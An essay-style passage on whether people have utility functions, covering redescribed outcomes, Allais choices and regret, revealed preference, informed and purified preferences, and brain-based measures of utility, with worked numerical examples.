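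Both motives seem to have counterparts in the brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) increased with the opportunity to gain knowledge, whether the news was likely to be good or bad. Regions associated with dopamine responded to the opportunity as they would to something valuable, but only when the news was likely to be good. A curve that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between could produce the same pattern of choices, because it can lie above the straight line when good news is unlikely and below it when good news is likely.

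### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Philosophers also assign utilities to beliefs for a different purpose, which is to argue for rules about what it is rational to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), an epistemic utility function measures the "purely epistemic value" of a person's beliefs in a given state of the world. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −2, anyone who believes two statements that can't both be true scores −1 at best, so she would do better to believe neither and score 0.

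A common way to measure the accuracy of a credence is to penalise the square of its distance from the truth. If Lena has a credence of 0.5 in good news, her penalty is 0.25 whatever the result, and if she knows the result, it is zero. Pettigrew describes a counterpart of Good's theorem, which the philosopher Graham Oddie proved in 1997: gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's credences. By this standard, Lena should always take the call on Monday, however much she enjoys hoping.

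The two kinds of utility can conflict completely, as the table shows when Lena's days of waiting are worth √p. The last row adds a pill that would convince her she is well, whether or not she is.

| Option | Average penalty for inaccuracy | Value of each day |
|---|---|---|
| Call on Monday | 0 | 0.5 |
| Call on Friday | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Take the pill | 0.5 | 1 |

Caplin's utilities and epistemic utilities both assign a number to a belief together with the facts. Caplin's describe what a person cares about, and she may prefer a comforting falsehood. Epistemic utilities measure how well her beliefs represent the world, whether or not she cares about that. If she is curious, she may want accurate beliefs for their own sake. Accuracy is then part of her ordinary utility too, and she weighs it against hope, money and everything else she wants.

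## If outcomes may include beliefs, can the theory still be wrong about anyone?

Lena's wish to hear her result early fits expected utility theory if "ill, and told on Monday" counts as a different outcome from "ill, and told on Friday". The triviality objection is that if theorists may divide outcomes whenever they need to make a choice fit, nothing anyone does can count against the theory.

Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Now treat "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" as two different outcomes. His ranking, from best to worst, is "A instead of B", B, C, "A instead of C". The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, which has no cycle, although he would still make the same choices.

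The same trick weakens the money pump argument. After three swaps, Nora is back in the small flat and €30 poorer. But if "the small flat instead of the large one" counts as a new outcome, she can say she paid for something she didn't have before.

Some divisions of this kind are reasonable. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains. It seems fair to count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

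Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when he could buy Volkswagen, and Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, but he likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences are circular and look plainly irrational, yet the method that works for Maurice works just as well for Herb.

### Nothing, with regret

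Redescribing the outcomes also removes the Allais violation. Suppose a woman would find it worse to get nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 than to get nothing when she would probably have lost anyway. Let each dollar add one unit of utility, and let the regret subtract r units.

| Lottery | Prizes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing with regret | 2,409 − 0.01r |
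| L2 | $2,400 for certain | 2,400 |
| L3 | 33% chance of $2,500 | 825 |
| L4 | 34% chance of $2,400 | 816 |

She prefers L3 to L4, and prefers L2 to L1 if r is more than 900. Her choices now maximise expected utility, and she doesn't have to distort any probabilities.

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object that this rescues the independence axiom only by making it irrelevant. Before the redescription, L1 and L3 matched on the tickets that matter, so the axiom linked her two choices. Afterwards they don't match, so the axiom no longer constrains her choices. Baccelli and Mongin think a successful defence would show that the axiom requires her second choice, given her first.

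They also call the redescription incomplete. If she takes L2 and draws one of tickets 2–34, she misses the extra $100 that L1 would have paid, and she may regret that too. If this regret subtracts 50 units, r must exceed 2,550 for her to prefer L2.

She could also regret choosing L3. If she draws ticket 1, she gets nothing, while L4 would have paid $2,400. If her regret depends only on what the other lottery would have paid on the same ticket, it is just as strong as it would be after losing in L1. Any r large enough to make her choose L2 then makes her choose L4 too, and the Allais pattern disappears. To get the pattern back, we have to say that losing hurts more in L1 because she was almost certain to win. But then the value of a result depends on how likely the other results were, which the axiom was supposed to rule out. Baccelli and Mongin similarly conclude that existing theories of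 regret and disappointment can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

### Which differences may count?

The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that, without limits on how theorists interpret outcomes, expected utility theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Philosophers have since proposed several limits.

Broome would separate two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's outcomes pass this test if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, since that makes staying at home worse. Regret passes too, because it is unpleasant. So does relief at knowing, because four days of worry are a good reason for Lena to want the call on Monday. But the principle doesn't limit how much these feelings may count, so a woman whose regret is worth $900 passes as easily as one whose regret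 is worth $9.

It is also hard to say which feelings qualify. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice expects that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide the outcome, Herb can ask why his hatred of certain pairings isn't. Broome would need a list of acceptable feelings, which can't be derived from consistency alone. He accepts this, and uses the problem to argue against the view, associated with Hume, that reason can criticise only combinations of preferences, never a single one.

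Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, objects that Broome's principle misidentifies the fault. Suppose someone prefers x to y, although rationality requires indifference, and pays to get x. On Broome's principle, x and y have the same utility for her, so she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks instead that her choice serves her desire, but the desire is irrational. This seems right if we want a utility function to describe her mind, because an unreasonable feeling can affect her choices as much as a reasonable one.

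The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking whether the person cares about the difference. Mamou (2018) explains how this would work in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care how the options were related, his preferences would be irrational. If he does care, he should also have a preference between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. He can imagine that choice but never face it, because staying at home is cowardly whenever he could go mountaineering.

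By this standard, the theory can be wrong about someone. A woman violates the axiom if she says that getting nothing would feel the same in either case and makes the Allais choices because she misread the table. Similarly, if Lena doesn't mind suspense, we can't cite her relief to explain why she paid for an early call.

However, the test is too permissive, because Herb really does care which shares he is turning down. It may also exclude people who seem reasonable. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking the question that vindicates Maurice doesn't vindicate her. Dreier could ask about every possible pairing, but this soon becomes impractical. With ten options, each of which could have any of the other nine as its alternative, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs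 of them to compare.

Baccelli and Mongin think that a limit based on people's actual preferences is the best available, but they doubt that asking people questions will settle hard cases. A woman who makes the Allais choices can say that she would have regretted losing. But she may not understand a theorist's table that lists "nothing" as two outcomes, and anticipated regret could influence her without being part of any outcome.

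A stricter limit would require evidence of the feeling that is independent of the choice it is supposed to explain. Some evidence of this kind exists for a taste for advance information, which contributed to value signals in monkeys' lateral habenula. This supports counting early knowledge as part of an outcome, at least for monkeys waiting a few seconds for a drink. For the Allais choices, researchers could compare a woman's brain activity when she gets nothing after L1 and after L3. A difference would suggest that she feels the two losses differently, but not that she foresaw this when she chose, or that the feeling was worth more than $900 to her.

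Her other choices would better show how strong the feeling is. Suppose she turns down L1, but would give up a sure $2,400 for a 90% chance of $2,700 and a 10% chance of nothing. If each dollar still counts equally, this gamble is worth 2,430 − 0.1r, so r must be less than 300. Turning down L1 required an r of more than 900. No single value for regret fits both choices, so the theory is wrong about her, unless we now treat getting nothing after a 1% risk as a different outcome from getting nothing after a 10% risk.

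We could keep adding such distinctions forever, but each one makes the theory less useful for predicting her next choice. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to describe outcomes in whatever way best balances simplicity against fit with all of a person's preferences. This limit on distinctions seems the most useful for describing people, because it doesn't require us to decide which feelings are rational, and a utility function can still fail to describe someone.

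Schwarz would accept no limits. Like timtyler, Schwarz holds that a utility function can fit any behaviour, but adds that a general theory of acting on one's goals should allow this, since someone's only goal might be to behave in exactly that way. Schwarz thinks much of the dispute is over what "utility function" means. Economists often want a utility function for material goods, to predict what people will buy, and that function can easily be wrong. Philosophers want one that covers everything a person cares about. But we learn nothing about Herb from hearing that he has a utility function in the philosophers' sense unless we also know what is in it.

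Filipović would rather stop dividing outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life. Circular preferences are a mistake for Herb, who is trying to make money, but may not be for Maurice, who is choosing a holiday.

### Impossible acts

Detailed outcomes also cause a technical problem. Savage's theorem requires preferences among all possible acts, and an act can assign any outcome to any state. The Allais tickets, for example, give three states (ticket 1, tickets 2–34 and tickets 35–100) and four outcomes: $2,500, $2,400, nothing, and "disappointment at an unlikely loss" (getting nothing when the chance of that was only 1%).

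There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 acts, and 37 of them include the disappointment. Only four of these make sense, those where ticket 1 brings the disappointment and all the other tickets pay money. One of the other 33 brings disappointment at an unlikely loss whichever ticket she draws, which is contradictory because the loss would then be certain.

Savage can't avoid the problem by keeping outcomes simple, because he needs each outcome to be equally good in every state. That is why it helped to divide £100 into two outcomes, one for high inflation and one for low. His version of the independence axiom, the sure-thing principle, also seems reasonable only if outcomes include any regret. Adding such detail makes the axioms more plausible but increases the number of impossible acts the theorem needs.

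How much this matters depends on what a utility function is. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood distinguishes coherence axioms, such as transitivity, from structure axioms, which require a person to have complete preferences over a rich set of options. If utility is a real strength of preference, it may exist even when the structure axioms fail, though we can't then use the theorem to prove it. If utility only redescribes preferences, someone without preferences about impossible acts has no unique utility function. A mentalist can also treat the impossible acts as thought experiments, but a behaviourist can't observe anyone choosing between them.

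Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it ranks only propositions that the agent considers possible. The woman can consider how bad it would be to suffer disappointment at an unlikely loss without imagining it on every ticket. But unless her desirabilities are unbounded, her preferences may then fit two sets of credences that differ on which of two events is more likely, like those of the two women who ranked news about the weather in the same order. This is a particular problem here because "disappointment at an unlikely loss" describes an outcome partly by how likely she thought the loss was. Her choices alone may not tell us whether she thought the loss unlikely, and so whether that outcome occurred.

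To restore uniqueness, the philosopher James Joyce suggests supplementing the axioms about a person's preferences with axioms about which events she thinks more likely. He thinks we should never have expected preferences alone to determine a person's beliefs. Bradley showed in 1998 that extending Jeffrey's theory to statements such as "if it rains, they will cancel the match", and adding some further axioms, also makes the credences unique.

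### What did Romeo choose?

To infer someone's preferences from his choices, we need to know his beliefs, even if he doesn't care what he believes. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people prefer without reference to their states of mind. One of his examples is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is asleep, so his real options are to die or to live with her. If we inferred his preference from his choice between these options, we would wrongly conclude that he would rather die than live with Juliet.

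Romeo likes life with Juliet best, then death, then life without her. We can infer from his choice that he prefers death to life without her only if we know that he thinks she is dead. He cares about Juliet herself, and his belief about her matters only because it determines what he thinks he is choosing between.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this requires only a "limited mentalism". The economist should list Romeo's options as he sees them, which are to die or to live without Juliet. He chooses to die, so he prefers death to life without her, and his preference is still just a choice. Thoma adds that the economist has to attribute beliefs or perceptions to Romeo, but not desires. These beliefs can be as simple as "Juliet is dead", and needn't involve the long combinations of circumstances that Thoma thinks people seldom have attitudes to. The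 economist can still ignore whether Romeo acted on impulse or after long reflection.

Thoma's reply answers the objection that a preference can't be a choice if the chooser is mistaken. But the economist still can't learn what Romeo believes from his choice alone, since he would act the same way if he knew Juliet was alive and wanted to die anyway. She would have to ask him, or find out what news had reached him. A behaviourist who accepts Thoma's reply can therefore keep the claim that preferences are choices, but not Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that choices are the only evidence economists need.

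Thoma's reply doesn't answer the triviality objection either. She requires the description of the options to be consistent with the agent's beliefs, and Herb correctly believes that he is turning down Volkswagen when he buys Fiat. "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" therefore satisfies her condition, and under that description his preferences no longer form a cycle. A behaviourist can't exclude this description by asking what Herb cares about, because that would reintroduce desires. But the behaviourist can require each distinction to help predict choices.

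Lena's early phone call could meet that requirement. The behaviourist doesn't have to mention relief, because anyone can observe whether the clinic phones on Monday or Friday. If Lena regularly pays for early calls, treating the day of the call as part of the outcome will help predict what she does next time, as long as she believes the clinic has her result.

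## Would correcting a person's mistakes and ignorance reveal a utility function?

Romeo's choice may show what he preferred given his beliefs, but most people would say he didn't get what he really wanted. If he had known Juliet was asleep, he would have waited for her to wake. This suggests correcting a person's preferences to what they would be if she knew the facts. Her real utility function would then be the one that fits the choices she would make with full information and no errors of reasoning, even if her actual choices break the axioms.

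In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, even if they rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. Her true preferences are those she would have if she "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice" (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice, but this exclusion is a moral judgement, since a sadist may be well informed and reason faultlessly.

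The philosopher Richard Brandt had made a similar proposal in 1979, based on what a person would desire if she were fully informed. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. The difference matters because a fully informed person has no use for a guidebook but would want her uninformed self to have one.

Brandt and Railton were explaining what is good for people, not how the mind works. On their accounts, each person would have a utility function only if her corrected preferences were complete and consistent and there were only one way to correct them.

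Some corrections are uncontroversial. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) mentions households choosing between energy suppliers. The product is identical, but the tariffs are so complicated that people often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less. But here the prices rank the options independently of anyone's judgement, and nothing similar ranks careers or places to live.

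### Learning what a life is like

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To be fully informed about two lives, a person would have to know what it is like to live each of them. Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument, which covers two ways the person might learn this.

A person could live the lives one after the other and remember them all, but earlier experiences would affect later ones. Suppose a woman is choosing between life in a remote village and life in a city. Village life is worth 6 to her if she lives it first, and city life is worth 7 if she lives that first, but either is worth 3 less if she lives it second, because it no longer feels new.

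| Order | Village | City | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village first | 6 | 4 | Village |
| City first | 3 | 7 | City |

She has tried both lives whichever came first, but the order determines which she prefers. We could add 3 to the life she tried second, but only if we already knew how much the order had changed her experience.

Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next. Every life would then be new to her, but her verdicts might conflict. She might care most about quiet after years in the village and most about excitement after years in the city. To settle the disagreement, she would have to remember both lives at once, which forgetting was supposed to make unnecessary.

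The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to feel how much this hurts them. Her fully informed self would have to feel it, and might want her to stop. But the actual woman may not care what that self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary version of her would love it. The second objection is that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

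Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Norlin also points out that the objections don't apply if "fully informed" means knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly argues that Sobel's objections no longer hold if the informed judge may sometimes be wrong. A commenter adds that there may be no answer to which of two lives is better for someone, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

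These replies make it plausible that information usually improves preferences, but they no longer support the idea that it leads to a single utility function. If some lives can't be ranked, even a well-informed person has a family of utility functions, like Nora with her range of exchange rates.

*Against utilitarianism* also quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who questions why we should correct preferences. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right. Likewise, correcting someone's preferences makes sense if they are evidence of what is good for her, but it is harder to see why we should correct them if they determine what is good for her. Romeo's case avoids this problem because he already preferred life with Juliet to death, and the missing fact would only have helped him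 get what he wanted. The problem does arise for the woman choosing between the village and the city, because the information changes what she wants.

### How Savage changed his mind

Even a person who knows all the facts may be able to correct her preferences in more than one way. Savage himself made the Allais choices when he first saw the following gambles.

| Gamble | Nothing | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
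|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violates his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, 89 of which made no difference to either choice. Both choices therefore depended only on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

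If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $2,500,000 has a utility of 1, Savage's decision implies that $500,000 has a utility above 10/11. Suppose another person with the same initial preferences looks at gambles 3 and 4 first. She feels sure that a 10% chance of the larger prize is better than an 11% chance of the smaller one, which implies that $500,000 has a utility below 10/11. To be consistent, she switches from gamble 1 to gamble 2. She and Savage started with the same preferences and facts, and both now satisfy the axioms, but they have different utility functions.

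Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reflections, but they see no reason to think those reflections led him to the only correct answer.

### The rational agent inside

Many economists who want to help people make better decisions use a method that Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

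We often can't tell which choice is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who received the mug first and could then sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

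In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to calculate corrected preferences. In their main example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who had answered a survey about health risks. The doctor fits cumulative prospect theory to the patient's answers, keeps the utilities and replaces the distorted weights with the true probabilities.

Suppose the patient said that living with his illness was exactly as good as a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, the illness seems to have a utility of 0.7. But if his other answers suggest that he gives a 70% chance a weight of only 0.6, the illness has a corrected utility of 0.6. An operation with a 65% chance of full health and a 35% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.65, so the doctor should operate. Yet the patient would have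 refused, because he wanted at least a 70% chance.

Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error. The survey told him the probabilities, and he could have repeated them correctly. He would have made a mistake if he had tried to calculate expected utilities with the wrong probabilities, but hardly anyone chooses by making that calculation. In their view, purification assumes that each person contains an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly.

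To test this assumption, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this may not settle which is better overall, because there is no known formula for weighing enjoyment against health. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning. He could make up a ranking to be consistent, but it wouldn't be a ranking that Joe already had.

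Infante and colleagues object to identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2, and the shell with fast, automatic thinking, called System 1. They argue that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Hausman answered that purification doesn't require an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and always regrets it, we can say that she would eat fruit if she were rational, without supposing that a rational being inside her wants fruit. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, but still see no general reason to think that inner rational agents exist.

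In a similar defence, Fumagalli argues that being well informed and consistent are conditions on preferences, whatever psychological process produced them, so economists can check whether preferences meet them without supposing an inner agent. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But it doesn't help economists choose between Savage's correction and the opposite one, since both result in preferences that meet the conditions.

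Fumagalli can accept this because he defends a weaker standard than Harsanyi's, on which preferences may be incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. He cites a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which counts one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose a woman values the mug at $3.12 when she chooses and $7.12 when she sells. By this rule, the mug is better for her than $2 and worse than $8, but the rule doesn't rank it against $5. Such limits can still be useful, but they give a range of utilities, not a single function. Fumagalli also cites evidence that people are often willing to revise intransitive choices when they notice them, so economists aren't the only people who want choices to be consistent.

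Infante and colleagues would accept purification if economists described it more modestly, as a way of making data fit a model. An economist who studies where unemployed people live has to assign one address to someone with two homes, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where that person really lives. Similarly, a doctor could use the patient's corrected utilities without claiming to have discovered what the patient really prefers.

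### Is there a utility function under the habits?

If thinking about ideal people doesn't identify a single utility function, perhaps the brain contains one that other processes hide. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, suggested this after reading a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who describes three systems that influence choices:

- The Pavlovian system makes animals approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. In a 1986 experiment, animals kept running towards food that moved away whenever they approached, although they could have brought it closer by retreating.
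- The habitual system, also called model-free, stores how well each action has worked in the past, but not what the action leads to.
- The goal-directed system, also called model-based, works out what each action would lead to and how good the results would be now.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese that is worth 10 to it. It then discovers that the cheese is poisoned, which makes it worth −50. The rat's goal-directed system connects the lever with the cheese and gives pressing a value of −50. Its habitual system still gives pressing a value of 10, because that system doesn't record that the lever produces cheese.

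Muehlhauser proposed that people break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms because these three systems disagree and all affect what people do. On reflection, people might reject the Pavlovian and habitual values and keep the goal-directed ones as their real utility function. He hoped this would help with coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But Muehlhauser warned that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine, or whether the goal-directed system uses a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer, because love and friendship might turn out to be in the other two systems.

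Sometimes it does seem right to ignore an automatic response. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which young children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. It would be odd to conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

But ignoring the Pavlovian and habitual systems wouldn't necessarily leave a utility function. Some people stand by their Allais choices on reflection, which suggests that deliberate, goal-directed thinking can violate the independence axiom too. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post also suggested that the goal-directed system ultimately gets its values from the Pavlovian system, in which case we couldn't discard the Pavlovian system and keep the values.

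The systems may not be separate enough for us to discard any of them. Sotala describes a 2009 experiment by Amy Tindell and colleagues with rats that normally disliked and avoided intensely salty tastes. When the rats' bodies lacked salt, they began to want it before they had tasted it in that condition. If they had relied on stored past experiences, they would have avoided the salt, so even a basic craving seems to depend on an animal's current needs, as goal-directed values do. This is evidence against a simple division between flexible planning and rigid impulses, though one experiment with rats doesn't show how the systems interact in people.

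Another commenter doubted the division because a plan can include a step that someone doesn't understand but that worked last time, and because a plan that arouses no desire won't lead anyone to act.

### Wanting, liking and remembering

The salt-deprived rats both wanted the salt and liked it, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes. Liking is close to how pleasant something tastes, while wanting is closer to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

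This makes it harder to say which preferences count as correct. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined Kelly, who craves a pickle milkshake but would find it disgusting. Telling her so might not end the craving, and she might then want to lose it, change her sense of taste, or try the milkshake and learn from the experience. The facts about milkshakes don't determine which of these her corrected self would choose. Sotala, who wants to define human values so that AI systems can learn them, gives priority to what people like, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

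The distinction also affects how we interpret recordings from neurons. A signal that matches a monkey's choices may show how much the monkey wants the juice, but not necessarily how much the monkey enjoys it.

Kahneman made a related distinction between decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. In 1997 Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring experienced utility from moment to moment and adding it up over time. People may remember an episode as better or worse than this total implies, because they tend to judge it by its worst moment and its end. Suppose we rate pain from 0 to 10 and use the average of the worst and last minutes as a simple measure of how bad people remember an episode to be.

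| Treatment | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Remembered pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8, 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Long | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 6 |

A patient who had tried both might choose the long treatment next time, although it involves more pain. The long treatment would then have higher decision utility for her but lower total experienced utility.

The total isn't obviously the right correction. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions two of the assumptions behind it: separability, which means roughly that a moment's contribution doesn't depend on the moments around it, and time neutrality, which means that no moment counts for more because of when it occurs. Someone who would rather have a life that starts badly and ends well than the reverse may reject both, and it is hard to call that an error. Mitrouchev also finds a lack of significant evidence for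 a gap between decision utility and experienced utility, and suggests that economists may have reason to return to decision utility.

Asking people how they feel doesn't settle the matter either. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their own happiness depend on which part of their lives they are thinking about. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) combines evidence from people's choices with their reports of how they feel. It studies cases where choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious, and describes the options by the sensations they produce. Someone who gives money to a charity collector at the door may prefer giving to refusing but wish the collector had never called, and her choice shows only the first preference.

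### What could a brain measurement settle?

In *(F)utility Exposed* (2019), Fumagalli gives two arguments against measuring utility directly in the brain to resolve conflicts between choices, memories and reports of happiness. The first is that attempts at such measurement face severe conceptual and evidential problems. The second is that even an accurate measure wouldn't directly show what is good for people.

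The first argument may become weaker as measurements improve. Dopamine neurons already track monkeys' utility curves for juice quite closely, but other neurons adapt to the range of values available, so a given firing rate doesn't correspond to a fixed value. Fumagalli (2025) adds that the same neural process may contribute to choices that help a person and to choices that harm her, while quite different processes may lead to equally good choices. The second argument doesn't depend on measurement quality, because even a perfect record of someone's craving for a cigarette wouldn't show whether satisfying it would be good for her.

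In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) agrees that brain data can't replace an argument about what is good for people, but thinks they can contribute to one under four conditions. Researchers must show that a brain signal measures what they think it does. They must compare their model of the decision with rival models that fit the same data. They must state and defend a standard of welfare. Finally, anyone who uses the results for policy must consider issues such as fairness and privacy. Zhu applies the same reasoning to AI systems trained on human feedback, whose internal reward signals do not measure what is good for their users.

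Zhu uses a model of addiction in which a person acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

U = λ × (long-run utility) + (1 − λ) × (short-run utility).

Here λ is the weight she gives to the long run. Suppose smoking a cigarette has a long-run utility of −4 and a short-run utility of 3, and not smoking has a utility of 0 on both. If λ is normally 0.7, smoking is worth −1.9 and she doesn't smoke. If the sight of a cigarette packet reduces λ to 0.3, smoking is worth 0.9 and she does.

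Brain data might show that λ falls when she sees the packet. This could count against the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's rival theory, in which addicts consistently pursue stable preferences and make no mistake. The two theories can predict the same behaviour but different prediction errors in the brain. But even if the data supported the model with λ, they wouldn't show that her long-run utilities are her real ones. Someone could hold that the pleasure of smoking counts too, and would then have to argue about how much it counts.

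Zhu applies the conditions to Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts sales according to a person's date of birth. The government's assessment of the law used no brain measurements. Zhu thinks such measurements could in principle help distinguish the two theories of why teenagers start smoking, but existing studies can't, because they mostly record smokers' responses to pictures and other cues, not their decisions to buy cigarettes. The assessment also valued each additional year of healthy life at £70,000. Brain measurements couldn't have supplied that figure, because it is a judgement about how much health is worth.
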